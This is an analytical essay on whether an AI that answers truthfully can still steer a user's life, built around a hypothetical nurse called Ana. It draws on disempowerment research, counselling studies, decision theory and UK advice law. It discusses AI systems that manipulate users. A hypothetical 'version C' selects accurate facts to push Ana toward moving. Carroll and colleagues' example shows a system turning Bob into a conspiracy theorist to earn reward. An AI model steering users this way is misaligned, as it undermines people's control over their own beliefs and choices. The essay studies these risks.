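The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. People appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some people in the second group had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found no clear case in this sample of someone adopting a value judgment that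 wasn't their own, but such a case would be visible only if the person noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

The high ratings for conversations with this potential come from a separate set of conversations that users had rated. In that set, ratings were also above average where people had apparently come to believe false things, but well below average where they had apparently acted against their values. Users may give low ratings when they regret what they did, but they have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold, so high ratings are poor evidence that a conversation didn't leave them with one.

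This matters for version B, which learned from ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use in training. They wrote 360 conversations likely to lead an AI to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the ones it chose from. That is a better result than the raw ratings would suggest, but a developer who relied on such a model still wouldn't be removing the problem.

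### What the study would make of Ana

Sharma and colleagues say that technology usually alters behaviour, and that this isn't disempowering in itself. Losing a skill needn't be disempowering either, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also accept deference, as when children follow their parents' guidance or adults choose to give someone authority over them. They judge each case by whether people end up with false beliefs, judgments that aren't theirs, or actions that go against their values.

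So Ana's new job, city and marital status don't count against the oracle, and neither does her trust in it. She would be disempowered if she moved because she had a false picture of the job market, or if she divorced because the answers had made her stop valuing her marriage. Accurate answers make the first less likely. The second depends on what she valued before she started asking, and that may not be clear from her questions.

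The rating method would be even less informative. Someone rating any of Ana's conversations for false beliefs would probably choose the lowest level, which describes an AI that gives accurate information and admits uncertainty. All three versions would get the same rating, because the rater sees only the words. A slanted answer could in principle score higher as biased information, but a rater would probably miss a slight slant spread over 200 answers.

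Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation separately. They argue that small distortions can compound, because people who act on a distorted belief end up in situations that reflect the distortion, but with this method they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. If Ana asked her 200 questions five at a time, they might treat the resulting 40 conversations as coming from 40 different people.

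Rates per conversation can also mislead us about people. Suppose an ordinary chatbot user has 40 conversations about relationships, each with an independent 8% chance of moderate or severe potential. The chance that at least one has it is

1 − 0.92⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The conversations surely aren't independent, and if most of the troubling ones belong to a few people, the typical user's chance of having one is much lower. The published rates don't show how those conversations are distributed among users. To find out whether months of answers weaken people's control over their lives, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and learn what they valued before they started asking.

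### Professions that tried to inform without directing

Sharma and colleagues draw their idea of values partly from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed nondirective therapy in the 1940s. Rogers's central hypothesis in *Client-Centered Therapy* (1986) is that people have vast resources within themselves for understanding and changing their lives. The therapist's task is to provide a climate in which people can use those resources. Rogers and those who learned from him should be the most likely to have shown that a person can help others for years without directing them.

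Genetic counsellors set themselves a similar task. They explain what an inherited condition or a test result means for someone, often during a pregnancy, and leave the decision to her. American counsellors adopted this principle, called nondirectiveness, at the end of the 1960s, partly to separate themselves from paternalistic medicine and eugenics. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* reports that Swiss law now includes it. Wertz and Fletcher (1988) surveyed 677 medical geneticists in 18 countries for *Attitudes of genetic counselors*, and between 92% and 94% regarded nondirective approaches as appropriate.

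Counsellors don't all mean the same thing by "non-directive". On one common definition, the counsellor aims not to guide the patient towards an outcome chosen in advance, which is close to the aim-based view of steering. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* analyses definitions from 31 geneticists in Poland, which often went further. Twenty-one included giving full and true information, and 21 included having no impact on the patient's decision, so at least 11 geneticists must have mentioned both. Taken literally, the two conflict, because people ask for a test result so that it can affect what they decide. But the examples the geneticists gave were milder, such as not imposing an opinion or not ordering a particular action.

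Recordings suggest that genetic counsellors often do more than inform. *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling* (Michie, Bron and colleagues, 1997) analysed transcripts of 131 consultations. The average consultation contained about 13 directive statements, made up of 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations (views about what clients did, thought or felt) and 1.7 reinforcements (encouragement that follows some of a client's remarks but not others). Neither the counsellors nor the clients described the sessions as uniformly nondirective. These counts don't separate trivial advice from advice about whether to continue a pregnancy, so they don't show how far the sessions changed anyone's decision. They do show that counsellors found it very hard to avoid directing people, even though their profession is committed to not doing so.

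Clients make steering harder to avoid when they ask for advice. According to *'It's a nightmare'*, a study of consent to children's genetic testing, parents often ask professionals what they would do. Some professionals never answer, some answer if the parents seem helpless, and others describe what other parents chose. The last response is especially relevant to an honest oracle, because it is accurate information that can influence people as advice does. If Ana asks what nurses like her usually do, "most of them leave" may influence her as much as "you should leave".

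### Encouragement that nobody planned

An honest oracle would give none of the advice or evaluation that Michie and colleagues counted. Reinforcement is harder to exclude, as Rogers's own practice shows.

In the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters found that they could change what people talked about by murmuring "hm-hm" after some remarks and not others. Critics immediately used this as evidence that Rogers directed his clients too. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* calls the aims of many of these studies somewhat naive in hindsight, because they ignored who was encouraging whom and in what context.

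In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax analysed excerpts from one of Rogers's long, successful therapy cases. Psychologists rated how much empathy, warmth and directiveness Rogers showed, and separately rated nine kinds of patient behaviour. Rogers's manner varied with five of the nine, which it shouldn't have done if he was accepting whatever the patient said. For example, he tended to respond more favourably when the patient showed insight or spoke in a style like his own.

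Truax then predicted that the patient would change in these five respects over the course of therapy, and not in the other four. He was right about four of the five and three of the four. If each prediction had been a coin toss, he would have got at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time, so this is only suggestive evidence. The study also covered just one patient, and someone in successful therapy might well gain insight whatever the therapist does. The evidence for how Rogers behaved is stronger than the evidence that his behaviour affected the patient.

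An oracle could encourage questions in a similar way, by answering some better than others. Suppose Ana asks another question on the same subject 70% of the time after a full, useful answer, and 50% of the time after a thin one. Then each time she raises a subject, she asks about 3.3 questions on average if the answers are full, and 2 if they are thin. If there is plenty of published data about flats and courses, but very little about nurses who stayed and were happy, version A will encourage her to keep asking about leaving. Checking the wording for bias wouldn't reveal this, because every answer can be as complete as the evidence allows.

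Ana probably wouldn't notice it. In one trial of telephone coaching for quitting smoking, coaches either chose the topics or let each caller choose from a list. *A randomized controlled trial of directive and nondirective smoking cessation coaching* reports that callers' ratings of the support they received didn't differ between the two approaches. The researchers therefore searched transcripts for differences in the coaches' language. Perhaps the coaches behaved too similarly, or perhaps people who want help pay little attention to who chose the topic.

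### If no influence is neutral

All this seems to support the objection that no one can inform a person without directing her. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* notes doubts about whether counsellors can be nondirective at all, because their relationship with clients is unequal and their framing of a risk can have unintended effects. If even Rogers's manner influenced his patient, it may seem pointless to ask whether Ana's oracle left her in charge.

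But none of the accounts of autonomy requires her to be free of influence. The objection rules out only the ideal of having no impact, which no accurate answer to a real question could meet. The amount of influence can still vary greatly. Bozarth (2026) describes early research in which judges listened to counselling sessions and could reliably tell directive counsellors from nondirective ones, which they couldn't have done if all influence were equally directive.

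The kind of influence also matters, and one plausible test is whether it would still work if the person noticed it. The rent in another city is just as good a reason after Ana realises it has affected her. Encouragement that comes only when she talks of leaving may lose its force once she sees the pattern. This test handles most everyday cases well, but it fails for the cleverest form of version C. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, people know exactly how the sender chose its assessment, and the assessment still influences them. To object to that influence, we also have to ask, as Raz and Pettit do, where its direction comes from.

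Less influence doesn't always leave people more in control either. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*, which compares two approaches to helping people change, points out that "directive" can mean pushing clients towards a way of thinking or simply giving them structure, such as information and skills. The opposite of pushing clients is supporting their autonomy, whereas without structure they are left to cope alone. An honest oracle never pushes Ana, but it also never asks in the third month whether her questions are still about her job. A good counsellor might have asked. The question would have influenced her, but she could have answered it while she still had more choices open to her.

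## Does it matter whether the changed life is better?

If Ana's new life is clearly better than her old one, many people will not care how she got it. She sleeps well, enjoys her work and is on good terms with her ex-husband, so a complaint about the oracle can seem pedantic. On the outcome-based view, answers that improve someone's life simply help her, and answers count as steering only if they leave her worse off.

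### Why free information helps an ideal decision-maker

The best support for this view is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by collecting free information before she chooses. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

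Suppose staying is worth 50 to Ana. Moving is worth 100 if it works out and nothing if it doesn't, and she thinks it has a 40% chance of working out. Moving is then worth 40 to her on average, so without more information she stays and gets 50.

Now suppose the oracle knows how the move would turn out and tells her when she asks. There is a 40% chance that she hears good news, moves and gets 100, and a 60% chance that she hears bad news, stays and gets 50. Before she asks, she can therefore expect

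0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

The answer is worth 20 to her. It also raises her chance of moving to 40%, from zero, which is a very large influence for one answer. But she moves only when moving gives her more of what she already wanted.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income could impose one tax system on the whole country, or it could give each state the system that works best there. The second plan can't produce a lower total, because no state earns less under it. The answers Ana might get are like the states. Without information, she has to choose one action for every case, but with it she can choose the best action for each answer. She can also ignore the answer and stay, so she never has to accept an expected value below 50.

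An imperfect answer can still help. If a test is right 80% of the time, whether the move would succeed or fail, a result of "promising" raises her chance of success to about 73%. She moves when she gets that result, and can expect 60 overall.

A system designed to get her to move could instead use the kind of assessment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. With these numbers, the assessment would be "promising" in every case where she would succeed and in two-thirds of the cases where she would fail, so a "promising" result would leave her just confident enough to go.

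| What Ana hears | Chance that she moves | What she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 44% | 60 |
| A perfect answer | 40% | 70 |
| The assessment designed to make her move | 80% | 50 |

Good's theorem holds even in the last row, because Ana is no worse off than if she had heard nothing. But she moves twice as often as she would with a perfect answer, so the size of a change in behaviour is a poor guide to how much good the information does.

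The theorem also concerns Ana's expected result, which can differ from her actual one. If 100 people in her position take the test that is right 80% of the time, 32 of them move and succeed, and each gains 50. Another 12 move and fail, and each loses 50, although taking the test was still sensible for them.

### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it uses up no money, time or opportunity. Ana's questions took up many of her evenings. Knowing the answer can also make her worse off. If she learns that the move would fail, she may enjoy her old life less than she did when she could still daydream about leaving. In the example, a perfect answer is still worth having unless bad news reduces the value of staying from 50 to below about 17. Wheeler notes that philosophers often treat apparent exceptions to the theorem this way, by looking for a hidden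 drawback of learning and weighing it against the benefit.

Making the observation must also not change the chances of success. Self-affecting questions fail this condition. If Ana would have committed herself to her course had she not asked, hearing that she has a 20% chance of finishing may itself stop her from getting the qualification.

She also has to update correctly, which includes allowing for how the system chose what to tell her. Suppose version C can always find some accurate fact that sounds as encouraging as a good result from the 80% test. If Ana treats that fact like a good test result, she will think the move is about 73% likely to succeed, and she will go. But she would have heard something equally encouraging whatever her prospects were, so her chance is still 40%. She can now expect 40, which is 10 less than if she had never asked, because she overestimated how much an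 accurate fact showed about her prospects.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A clock without markings has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, when it is odd. An even position misleads her in the same way. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. Looking will always make her buy the losing bet, so she should refuse to look even though looking is free.

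Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people can always tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow concede that other philosophers would describe the clock differently. In any case, Ana is unlikely to misread a written rent figure this way, though she may be much less sure what 200 answers together have told her.

A more ordinary problem is that she may have no exact probability to start from, only a belief that the move has between a 30% and a 60% chance of working out. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise in this way, at least under existing theories of how they should decide.

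Ana will still usually do better if she finds out what a course costs before paying for it. The theorem gives version A a strong defence for questions like that, where she knows what she wants but lacks a fact. The defence is weakest for the questions about her marriage, because the proof also assumes that each outcome is worth the same to her before and after she learns the answer.

### A move that changes what she wants

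The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform people in two ways. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself.

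If leaving her husband is such an experience, Ana can't fill in the numbers in the example. She doesn't know what living alone after a long marriage would be like, so she has no good basis for valuing it at 100. She also doesn't know what she will care about afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* observes that love changes people little by little, since no single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone. Ending a long relationship can change them again, especially if their sense of who they are depends on the other person.

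Asking people who have already made a change may not settle whether it would be better for someone who hasn't. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, a recorded talk, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell her that it's wonderful, but they are judging with vampires' tastes. Similarly, if Ana asks how nurses feel after a move and a divorce, version A can truthfully report that most are glad. She then knows how people feel after the change, but this doesn't settle whether it would be good by her present standards.

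Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know. According to the encyclopedia entry, Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks the obstacle is weak imagination, which varies from person to person, rather than a lack of knowledge that only experience can give. Ana may have lived alone before she married, or spent a month with a divorced friend. Paul replies to Harman that anyone who already knows enough won't find the experience transformative. Whether an experience is transformative then depends on the person, so a system that has only Ana's questions can't determine whether she is about to have one.

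Statistics could help Ana, but Moss points out a limit. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she'll have an epidural can't claim to know her own chance is 50%. Similarly, 70% of nurses who move might be glad they did, but the figure might be much lower for those who also divorce. When Ana asks about nurses in general, in the months before she has thought about divorce, version A will give her the 70% figure, which is accurate but describes the wrong group.

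### Better off in whose judgment?

Economists and lawyers have met the same difficulty with nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without removing any options. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) defends the standard he and the economist Richard Thaler proposed, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, not the designer's.

This standard is often easy to apply. One of his characters, Meredith, wants to lose weight. Her city makes restaurants display calorie counts, she picks lighter meals, and she is glad to have the labels. The standard works because she wanted to lose weight before she saw them. Ana's question about the nurses' pay scale is similar if she already wanted to earn more.

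Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and emphasises what he stands to lose without it, so he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it and emphasises what he would lose by having it, and he follows that advice too. Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no basis for choosing between the two worlds, since Thomas will be content with his decision and think himself better off either way.

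He thinks the standard still has some use, because it excludes outcomes that people later dislike. For cases like Thomas's, he suggests studying people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. If most nurses who had all the relevant facts stayed with their husbands, and most of those who consulted a particular system left, that would be a reason to examine the system, but it wouldn't show which choice was better for Ana.

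Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, objects that Sunstein and Thaler switch between two interpretations of the standard. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of the exchange, gives a further objection. If people's preferences depend on the context in which they choose, we can't use those preferences to decide which context to put them in. If Ana prefers the other city after reading about its flats, but prefers her marriage after reading about couples who recovered from a bad year, neither preference can settle what she should have read. An honest oracle that answers whatever she asks leaves that decision to her, but only to the extent that her question has a single answer.

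In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply this point to the kind of change Ana went through. They argue that the standard gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their decision either way. They think direct measures of welfare might resolve some of these cases, though such different lives may be hard to compare on one scale.

### Earlier, later and averaged preferences

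*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem mathematically. Most methods for training an AI system to do what people want assume that those wants stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let a person's "reward function", the scores she would give each outcome, change over time, partly because of what the system does. They then ask which scores the system should try to maximise.

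Ana's case shows how much the answer matters. Suppose the move succeeds and changes what she values. Before the move, she rates a year of her old life at 50 and a year of the new one at 30. Afterwards, she rates the new life at 90 and the old one at 20.

| Whose preferences count | A year of staying | A year of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier Ana's | 50 | 30 | Staying |
| The later Ana's | 20 | 90 | Moving |
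| Both, equally | 35 | 60 | Moving |
| Both, with 80% of the weight on the earlier | 44 | 42 | Staying |

The average favours moving unless the earlier Ana gets more than about 78% of the weight, and the table gives no basis for choosing that weight. It is also unclear why the later Ana's rating of 20 should count against the old life, since she never exists if Ana stays.

Ana could instead rate each year by the preferences she has at the time. Suppose her preferences take a year to change. Over one year, staying scores 50 and moving scores 30. Over two years, staying scores 100 and moving scores 120 (30, then 90). A system trained to maximise her satisfaction could therefore favour either choice, depending on how many years it was trained to consider.

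Carroll and colleagues show why this should worry us with the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. Once converted, he loves them, and the system gains 100 points each time. From the third step onwards, converting him earns the system more points than it loses. Bob ends up delighted with a change that would have horrified him beforehand.

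A person's earlier preferences can be bad guides too. Charlie, another of their characters, asks a therapy chatbot for help and at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them. Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that served his earlier ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

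They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes a system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing, as judged by every version of the person who could result. Helping Ana to move fails this test because the earlier Ana rates the new life 20 points lower. If learning what nurses earn is a step towards that life, the rule might forbid telling her.

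Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence on Bob seems welcome, such as one where he learns to enjoy something difficult and worthwhile. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether a system has corrupted or educated someone. We also need to know about the change itself, such as whether it left Bob better or worse at judging evidence.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count. A good friend of Ana's might refuse to push her either way until Ana had spent a few weekends in the other city, and wouldn't calculate a weighted average of Ana's preferences.

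### What studies of AI advice have found

If outcomes matter, it would help to know whether people who consult AI systems end up better off, but there is little evidence so far. Most of the British participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following GPT-4o's advice. The researchers also combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the two groups' scores were almost the same.

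People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But the difference was at least as large among those who had received tips about their hobbies, so the content of the personal advice probably doesn't explain it. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow suggestions and feel better. Averages can also hide harm to individuals, so the researchers counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. They made up about 6–8% of every group.

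The trial doesn't show that personal advice from AI is useless. It had no group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so it can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. Three weeks is also far too soon to judge a change like Ana's. In the example above, she would be less satisfied during her first year in the new city than if she had stayed, so a study that ended then would make a successful move look like a failure.

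In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 participants to talk to a language model about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. Unlike Ana's oracle, the model introduced each day's topic and opened the conversation, so its answers weren't purely requested, and it also gave advice.

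Participants became more willing to take the model's advice as the days passed, whether or not it had any information about them. Those whose model had instructions to personalise its answers were less willing than the others on the first day. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how much people regretted their decisions or what they had shared, or to their confidence in their own abilities. The researchers didn't report whether anyone's well-being improved.

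After the five days, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, the exception being the group whose model had used the questionnaire. If this effect lasts outside an experiment, someone in Ana's position could gradually lose the friends and colleagues who might have told her what the oracle left out. But the study had no group that spent the week getting advice from people, and five days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

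Both trials are better evidence of how readily people accept advice than of whether accepting it is good for them. Neither resembles eight months of accurate answers to someone's own questions. We don't yet know whether such answers generally improve people's lives or damage them.

### Could the outcome decide whether it steered her?

Whether the oracle steered Ana can't depend on later events that neither of them foresaw. Suppose she is happy for four years, then the hospital in the new city unexpectedly closes and she wishes she had never left. If a bad outcome turned influence into steering, the oracle would have begun to steer her four years after its last answer, and it would stop if she then found a better job.

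A good outcome doesn't show that nobody was steering either. Parents steer toddlers away from hot stoves. A version C that picked its answers purely to make Ana happy would still be choosing them for their effect on her life. Sunstein accepts this about the nudges he supports, which he says "steer people in a direction that will promote their welfare". Conversely, if version A tells Ana the correct rent for a flat and she moves in just before a flood, she suffers a harm that nobody steered her towards. The law may require a harm before it can give her a remedy, but whether she was harmed is a separate question from whether anyone steered her.

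Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. This definition doesn't depend on whether the change was good for the person, even though Carroll and colleagues care a great deal about outcomes.

A more careful defender of the outcome-based view might drop the idea that steering means harm, and instead compare Ana's choice with the one she would have made with full information. With a perfect answer, she moves in exactly the 40% of cases where moving suits her. With the assessment designed to make her move, she moves in 80% of cases. On this proposal, answers inform her when they bring her choice closer to the fully informed one, and steer her when they take it further away.

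This proposal is a big improvement. It counts the designed assessment as steering without needing evidence of what the system was aiming at, and it doesn't count a train timetable as steering. But it would also count a slanted version A as steering, even though that version has no aim. And it would not count a version C that secretly selected every answer to get Ana to move, provided that a fully informed Ana would have chosen to move. She might be grateful for the result, but the system would still have led her to it. The proposal describes how well a system informs people, which is worth measuring but is different from whether it steers them.

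It also needs a single fully informed choice to compare with. If the information would change what she wants, there may be two such choices. If Ana could experience both lives, she might choose the new one because living it had changed what she wants.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make version C harmless by giving it a kind aim. A system that picks answers for Ana's good has to use someone's judgment of what is good for her. With the numbers above, it will choose accurate answers that keep her at home if it uses the judgment of the woman asking the questions, and accurate answers that get her to leave if it uses the judgment of the woman she could become. Either way, it settles where she lives through a choice she doesn't know was made. Version A never has to make that choice, because its answers don't depend on what becomes of her.

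## How does the law treat accurate information that changes a life?

Lawyers have long had to separate informing people from directing them, because clients who lose money often blame whoever gave them the facts they relied on. If Ana lived in England, came to regret the move and took her transcript to a solicitor, he would look for a careless error, a suspect transaction or a forbidden technique rather than ask whether the oracle had steered her. 200 accurate answers may contain none of those three things.

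### Who is responsible for the decision?

The leading English case on supplying information is *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), a House of Lords decision usually called SAAMCO. Valuers had carelessly overvalued properties that lenders were taking as security. The lenders wouldn't have lent if they had known the true values. Their losses grew much larger when the property market fell. The Court of Appeal made the valuers pay for the losses caused by the fall as well, but the House of Lords disagreed.

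The UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017) quotes Lord Hoffmann's rule for people who have a duty to take care over information that someone else will use to make a decision. If they are careless, they are responsible "only for the consequences of the information being wrong". But someone who advises on whether to take a course of action has to consider all its potential consequences and, if careless, is responsible for all the foreseeable loss that follows from taking it.

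Lord Hoffmann illustrated this with a mountaineer who worries about his knee. A doctor examines it carelessly and tells him it is fit, so he goes on an expedition. He is injured there in a way that any climber might be and that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor's mistake is a cause of the injury, since the man would not have gone without it, but the doctor isn't responsible for the injury.

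Suppose the oracle's developer owes Ana a similar duty, which is far from obvious, and the oracle carelessly tells her that a flat rents for £900 a month when the true figure is £1,100. She moves because of the lower figure, and the move ends her marriage. The developer is responsible for, at most, the extra £200 a month. It isn't responsible for the divorce, which would still have happened if the rent really had been £900. If the figure had been accurate, the developer would owe her nothing, because no error would have caused her loss.

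In BPE, a businessman called Richard Gabriel lent a friend £200,000, believing it would pay to turn a disused heating tower into offices. His solicitor had carelessly left a statement to that effect in the loan document, but the friend meant to use most of the money to pay off his company's bank debt. The project failed and the building sold for £13,000. Gabriel would never have made the loan if he had known the truth, but he recovered nothing from the solicitors, because £200,000 would not have made the development viable and he would have lost his money even if the statement had been true.

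Lord Sumption explained that someone who supplies material for a client's own, broader assessment has "no legal responsibility" for the client's decision, even if he knows that the material is critical to it. This is about the strongest legal support for the claim that the oracle merely informed Ana. She would have stayed without its answers, but that doesn't make them advice.

But the comparison with a valuer is weaker than it looks. Lord Hoffmann noted that a valuer doesn't usually know what else the lender is considering, such as how much money it has available. Ana has asked her oracle 200 questions about her pay, her tiredness and her house, so it may have more information about her reasons than her sister does.

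Knowing Ana's reasons wouldn't be enough to make the oracle an adviser, though. Lord Sumption's distinction depends on who is responsible for working out what is relevant. The client does this and makes the overall assessment in an information case, while the adviser guides the whole process in an advice case. Ana mostly chose the topics herself, which suggests information, but when she asks "What are my options?" she is asking the oracle to work out some of what is relevant.

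This matters because an adviser can be careless without saying anything inaccurate. If the developer had taken responsibility for guiding Ana's whole decision, and the oracle never mentioned how often nurses regret such moves, the accuracy of everything else would be no defence. The damages can also be much larger. In one case that Lord Sumption discusses, a reinsurer wanted to pass on $11 million of a risk, and its broker arranged this so badly that the cover failed. The House of Lords held that the broker was responsible for the whole transaction, so the reinsurer recovered its entire $35 million loss.

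### What the answer was for

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021) made this division less rigid. Grant Thornton, a firm of accountants, had carelessly told a small building society that it could use hedge accounting. The society relied on this and bought long-term contracts to protect itself against interest rate changes. When the accountants discovered their mistake, the society found that it had too little capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid over £32 million to end the contracts early.

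The lower courts held that the accountants weren't liable for that cost. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they were, but halved the damages because the society had been overambitious. The court looked at the purpose of the accountants' duty, which it determined objectively from the reason for giving the advice. The society had wanted to know whether it could run its business this way within the capital rules, and it lost money because it couldn't. Asking what would have happened if the advice had been correct is now only a way to check the result. According to CMS's *Professional advice and duty of care*, the majority stopped using "advice" and "information" as technical terms and described a spectrum instead.

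On this approach, a developer can have different responsibilities for the same answer, depending on its purpose. If Ana asks only what a two-room flat rents for, the purpose is to tell her a price. But if she first explains that she can leave only if she can afford to live alone, a careless answer might make the developer responsible for the cost of breaking the lease when she runs out of money, because that is the risk she wanted to assess. The developer still wouldn't be responsible for her loneliness. How the developer markets the system would probably matter too, since people expect more from a guide to life's big decisions than from a search tool.

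Purpose here is judged objectively, so a hidden aim doesn't change it. Version C wants Ana to move, but the purpose of telling her the rent is to answer her question. As long as the answers are accurate and the developer hasn't taken on responsibility for her whole decision, these cases treat versions A and C alike. Their aim is to divide losses fairly between people who supply material and people who use it to make decisions, not to protect anyone from being steered by true statements.

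### When a selection of facts becomes advice

British financial regulation comes closer to that problem. Advising on investments is a regulated activity, so whether someone gives information or advice determines whether they need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The rules cover only particular investments, so they exclude nearly everything Ana asked. But suppose she also asks where to invest her share of the money from the house.

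The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* says that advice requires an element of opinion, and that facts don't become advice merely because a customer takes them into account. But information can be advice if it results from a selection that involves a value judgment and will tend to influence the decision. One example the FCA gives is information provided "on a selected, rather than balanced, basis". So a list of true statements about funds can be advice even if it contains no recommendation.

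The FCA counts the communication as advice even though the customer is free to ignore it. Karnofsky's case for tools relied partly on the user's similar freedom to discard what the program displays.

The guidance also suggests asking whether an impartial observer who knew the context and what passed between the parties would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the answers as advice. This test would make versions A and C hard to tell apart, because the observer sees the same words from both. The point about selection does distinguish them, since version C selected facts to influence Ana, but a regulator would have to examine the system to find that out. A slanted version A might also count as providing selected information, although nobody intended the slant.

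The customer's request also matters. If she asks for a recommendation, almost any response is likely to be advice, whereas a plain answer to a factual question may be only information. An honest oracle that gets only factual questions therefore starts out giving information rather than advice, as long as its selection of facts is balanced.

### Looking at a series of questions as a whole

The FCA's guidance in *PERG 8.30A Pre-purchase questioning (including decision trees)* covers a situation very like 200 separate exchanges, in which a firm asks a customer a series of questions and narrows down the products as she answers. When the questions end in particular investments, the FCA considers it necessary to look at the "process and outcome" as a whole, even though a firm might say that every step was factual.

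To decide whether a firm has given advice, the FCA considers what the firm said at the start about its service, when it offered any opinion, what role the questioner played, how many investments the firm highlighted at the end, and who provides them. If a customer asks for funds that lend to European companies and the firm shows her every match, it probably hasn't advised her. If it sorts other companies' funds by its own view of their riskiness, it probably has, even though she chose the level of risk. It has probably also given advice if it uses its own judgment to rate funds as "good value".

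The more a system uses what it knows about someone, the closer it comes to giving advice. One of the FCA's worked examples is a website that filters investments by a customer's age, marital status, finances, family plans and career plans. The FCA says this is likely to be a personal recommendation, meaning one presented as suitable for the customer or based on their circumstances. Ana's questions reveal most of those facts about her. If the oracle used them to choose three funds to show her, it would look much more like this website than like a price list. By contrast, the FCA doesn't usually count objective pop-up boxes as advice when they prompt a website's customers to think about their health or retirement date.

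An important difference is that the firm asks the questions in the FCA's examples, whereas Ana asked her own, so it would be odd to say that she followed somebody else's script. But under the FCA's approach, a series of exchanges can be advice even if no single exchange is. This applies to a decision tree, and it should also apply to version C, which can use each of Ana's questions to choose its next fact.

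### What changed in 2026

On 6 April 2026, Britain added a category of financial help between general guidance and full advice. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* explains that firms with permission can now make recommendations to groups of consumers who share a need or an objective. Nineteen firms had this permission when LBC published *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’*. Making a suggestion about pensions or investments to "people like you" is now a regulated activity with its own standards. Genetic counsellors' experience suggests that if Ana is told what most nurses like her do with their savings, she may hear it as a recommendation, although it isn't one.

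The FCA has also published rules for limited scope advice, which allow a firm to make a suitable recommendation on one decision without reviewing all of a customer's finances. Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms* reports that the rules take effect on 2 June 2027 and create no new regulated activity. They should help people who can't afford a full review. But someone might take limited advice on her pension, then her savings, then the money from her house, and each recommendation could be suitable even though nobody considered the three together. Firms will still have to consider anything relevant to their advice, so they may notice the worst combinations.

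The guidance on scripted questions dates from February 2018 and may change. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026) amended the manual that contains it. Actuarial Post's *FCA to help people with simplified advice plans*, published before the new rules, reported that the FCA was still planning to update its guidance on the boundary.

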